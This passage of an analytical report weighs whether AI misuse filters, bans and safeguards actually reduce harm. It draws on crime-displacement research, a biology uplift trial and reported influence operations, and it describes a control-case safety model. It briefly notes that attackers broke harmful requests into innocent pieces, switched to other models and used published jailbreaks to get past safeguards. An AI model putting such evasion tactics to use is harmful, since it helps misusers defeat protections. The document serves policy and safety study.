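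The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases are the most notable and novel examples of misuse, not typical ones. Only one of them involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That might mean those models' safeguards deterred criminals, few criminals had access to them, or the people misusing them were better at hiding it.

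### How much activity moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because a police crackdown on one street might only push crime onto the next. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of observations and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or forms that the measure hadn't targeted. In *Hot spots policing and crime reduction*, Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) similarly found that when police concentrated on a few high-crime places, crime in the surrounding area was more likely to fall than to rise.

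Research on online communities also suggests that displacement is partial. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed the members of two large hateful forums that Reddit closed in 2015. More accounts than expected stopped using Reddit, and those that stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The study had no data on what people did after leaving the site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both became smaller and less active, but members of one, devoted to Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. A ban can therefore reduce the number of people involved while making those who remain more toxic.

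Displacement is probably more common after a chatbot blocks a request than after police patrol a street or a site bans a community. A burglar has to learn a new street, and a banned community loses the members who don't follow it to the new site, but someone who wants a phishing email needs only another chatbot. A block works most like policing when the user is acting on impulse and would drop the idea at the first obstacle, whereas a state-backed team with a budget and a deadline will keep trying.

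A block may prevent some harm even when people switch to another service, if that service helps them less. Suppose 70% of blocked users switch and get 80% as much help there. They would cause 56% of the harm that the blocked help would have added, so the block would still prevent 44%. Nobody has published either percentage for any AI company.

### What the answer would have added

The best evidence on how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the researchers used a harmless one. About half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also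 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range expected by chance. At growing cells, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this difference could also be due to chance. Participants with AI struggled most with assembling DNA, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

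A perfect biology filter would have left the AI group with only the internet, like the other group. The difference between the groups is therefore the most that such a filter could have prevented among people like these, and there was no measurable difference on the main outcome.

But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later fitted a statistical model that pools results across all the tasks and estimates that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, that implies about 87 with AI. Blocking every request would then prevent about 21 completions per 1,000 novices, but the interval runs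 from 20 more completions to 89 fewer. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI helped somewhat even though few people finished.

Completing the tasks also required less than an attack would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. Blocking a novice's biology question in mid-2025 therefore probably prevented very little harm on average. It could still have been worthwhile, because even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic matters a great deal.

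This result may not hold for later models or more skilled users. The models in the trial, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, are now old. Their mistakes with DNA sequences held participants back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer of them. Participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for them to analyse. Someone with laboratory training could benefit more than a novice because they would recognise a wrong answer. The researchers say their estimate may not be appropriate as a worst case.

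OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models had given the hackers it banned no capabilities beyond those available from public sources. That is reassuring about the requests its filters missed, but it also suggests that blocking other requests prevented less harm. A company can't claim both that its model gives attackers no help and that each block prevents an attack. The models probably saved the hackers time, for instance by helping them write phishing emails faster and with fewer language mistakes. Anthropic therefore looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation as well as in new abilities.

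### Takedowns and reach

For influence campaigns, some of the harm depends on how many people the material reaches, which ban counts and block counts don't measure. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a Russian operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. Another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so the difference in views probably had little to do with the text. A filter that evaluates the prompt can't detect what kind of account will post the result.

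In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two unusually successful influence campaigns. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, from 1 (least) to 6 (most). Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five had scored above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reported that, of the two new campaigns, the Russian one scored 5 and the Iranian one scored 4.

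The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

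If a filter had blocked the script for a recording that forced a government to respond, the block count would have risen by one. Blocking a batch of comments that nobody read would also have raised the count by one, or by several if each comment needed its own request.

Reach is a better measure than takedowns, but it isn't the same as harm. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, most of whom may never have seen the articles. An official denial shows that officials were worried, but it is weak evidence of how many people believed the claim. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

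It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The research centre's staff wrote most of its material themselves, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Banning the accounts removed that help, but the Iranian articles had already been appearing since July 2025.

Blocking can even have a drawback here. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. OpenAI's investigators used reports on pay and hiring to work out that the Russians probably controlled the research centre. If a filter had blocked the operatives on their first day, OpenAI would have had far less to expose. With some users, watching for a while and then exposing the whole operation may prevent more harm than blocking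 them early, although the operation continues in the meantime.

### Joining the links in one estimate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two arguments that a developer can make about misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't help enough to matter. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous but argues that the safeguards contain it. Results like those of the laboratory trial support an inability case. When newer models make that case too weak, the developer needs a control case. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is the most complete public attempt to show what a control case would involve.

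Experts first write a set of requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person has gotten answered after each hour of work. The developer doesn't ban the red-teamers, because constant bans would interrupt their work. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time for each ban the red-teamers would have received. The developer then combines everyone's results into E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

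Experts estimate the other inputs to the uplift formula, including how long people are willing to persist, and Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant. One equation then connects the safeguards to the risk:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success after a given time with the unprotected and the protected assistant, respectively. Someone who has made r requests has the same chance of success with either assistant, but takes E(r) longer to make them with the protected one.

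Suppose an attack takes 60 requests, made at two a day, and getting them all past the safeguards adds 60 days. An attacker needs 90 days instead of 30. Suppose also that 1,000 people try in a year, that 400 of them would persist for 30 days but only 100 for 90, and that one in ten of those who finish succeeds. The safeguards cut the number of successful attacks from 40 to 10. If 5 would have succeeded without the assistant, its uplift falls from 35 attacks to 5.

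That result depends heavily on how long people persist. If 250 of the 1,000 would keep going for 90 days, there would be 25 successful attacks and the uplift would be 20, four times as high. Persistence is probably the weakest input, because nobody has observed enough would-be mass murderers to know how patient they are. Red-teaming can improve the estimate of E(r), but it can't show how many people would give up.

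Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, but argue that all can be made conservative. One is that attempts are independent, which stops being true when someone publishes a working jailbreak. They test this in a simulation where the safeguards suddenly fail completely. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, so a developer that responds within one month would act in time. An attack that needs only a few requests would leave no such margin, and they acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify for harms of that kind.

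The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests as before, only more slowly, but the users in OpenAI's reports broke their requests into innocent pieces or took the difficult ones to another AI model. An attacker who uses the protected assistant only for questions it answers freely would lose much less time than E(r) suggests. The comparison with a world without the assistant should also include rival AI models, or harm that would have happened anyway will be attributed to the assistant.

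Much of the evidence in the finished safety case is listed only as "expert assessment", and none of the inputs is a count of blocked requests. Building the case is still useful because it shows which judgments the conclusion depends on, and a developer can vary those judgments to see how much the conclusion changes.

### Deterrence and delay

Focusing on misses can understate the value of filters. Some people never try because they expect a block or a ban, and others give up halfway. No count of misses includes these benefits. The safety case includes the delay that safeguards cause, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it also leaves out people who are deterred from starting.

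Deterrence can reduce harm while making a filter look worse. Suppose 1,000 people a month each make one harmful request, and the filter stops 900. The company then starts reporting serious offenders to the police, and the 800 least determined people stop trying. The other 200 are more skilled, and the filter stops only 120 of their requests. Recall, the share of harmful requests stopped, has fallen from 90% to 60%, and blocks have fallen by 87%, but the filter now misses 80 requests instead of 100. Whether harm has fallen depends on who remains, since 80 missed requests from determined people could easily do more damage than 100 from a mixed group.

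Some evidence suggests that exposure changes behavior. After Meta and OpenAI published reports on Stop News, the French agency VIGINUM found that the campaign's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically". OpenAI saw the same shift when the campaign returned. But the operators had also begun making videos with other companies' tools, so this looks more like a change of method than a retreat. The reports do show that enforcement makes extra work for criminals. After WhatsApp banned one scam network's investment groups, the scammers had to invent a story for their victims about a competitor's false reports.

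Filters also deter people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine sends much the same text as a scammer who wants it translated. If a block discourages that person from asking again, the lost help won't appear in any count either.

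Deterrence leaves no record in the log, so a company can credit it with almost any effect, which is the problem Herley described. A company could test for deterrence, however, by showing a clear warning about bans and police reports to a random half of the users it has flagged once, then comparing how many in each half try again. That would measure deterrence on its own service, but some of the users who stopped might have gone elsewhere. To find them, companies would have to share information about banned accounts. OpenAI discovered in roughly this way that the actor it had banned was using Claude, and only because Anthropic had published the details.
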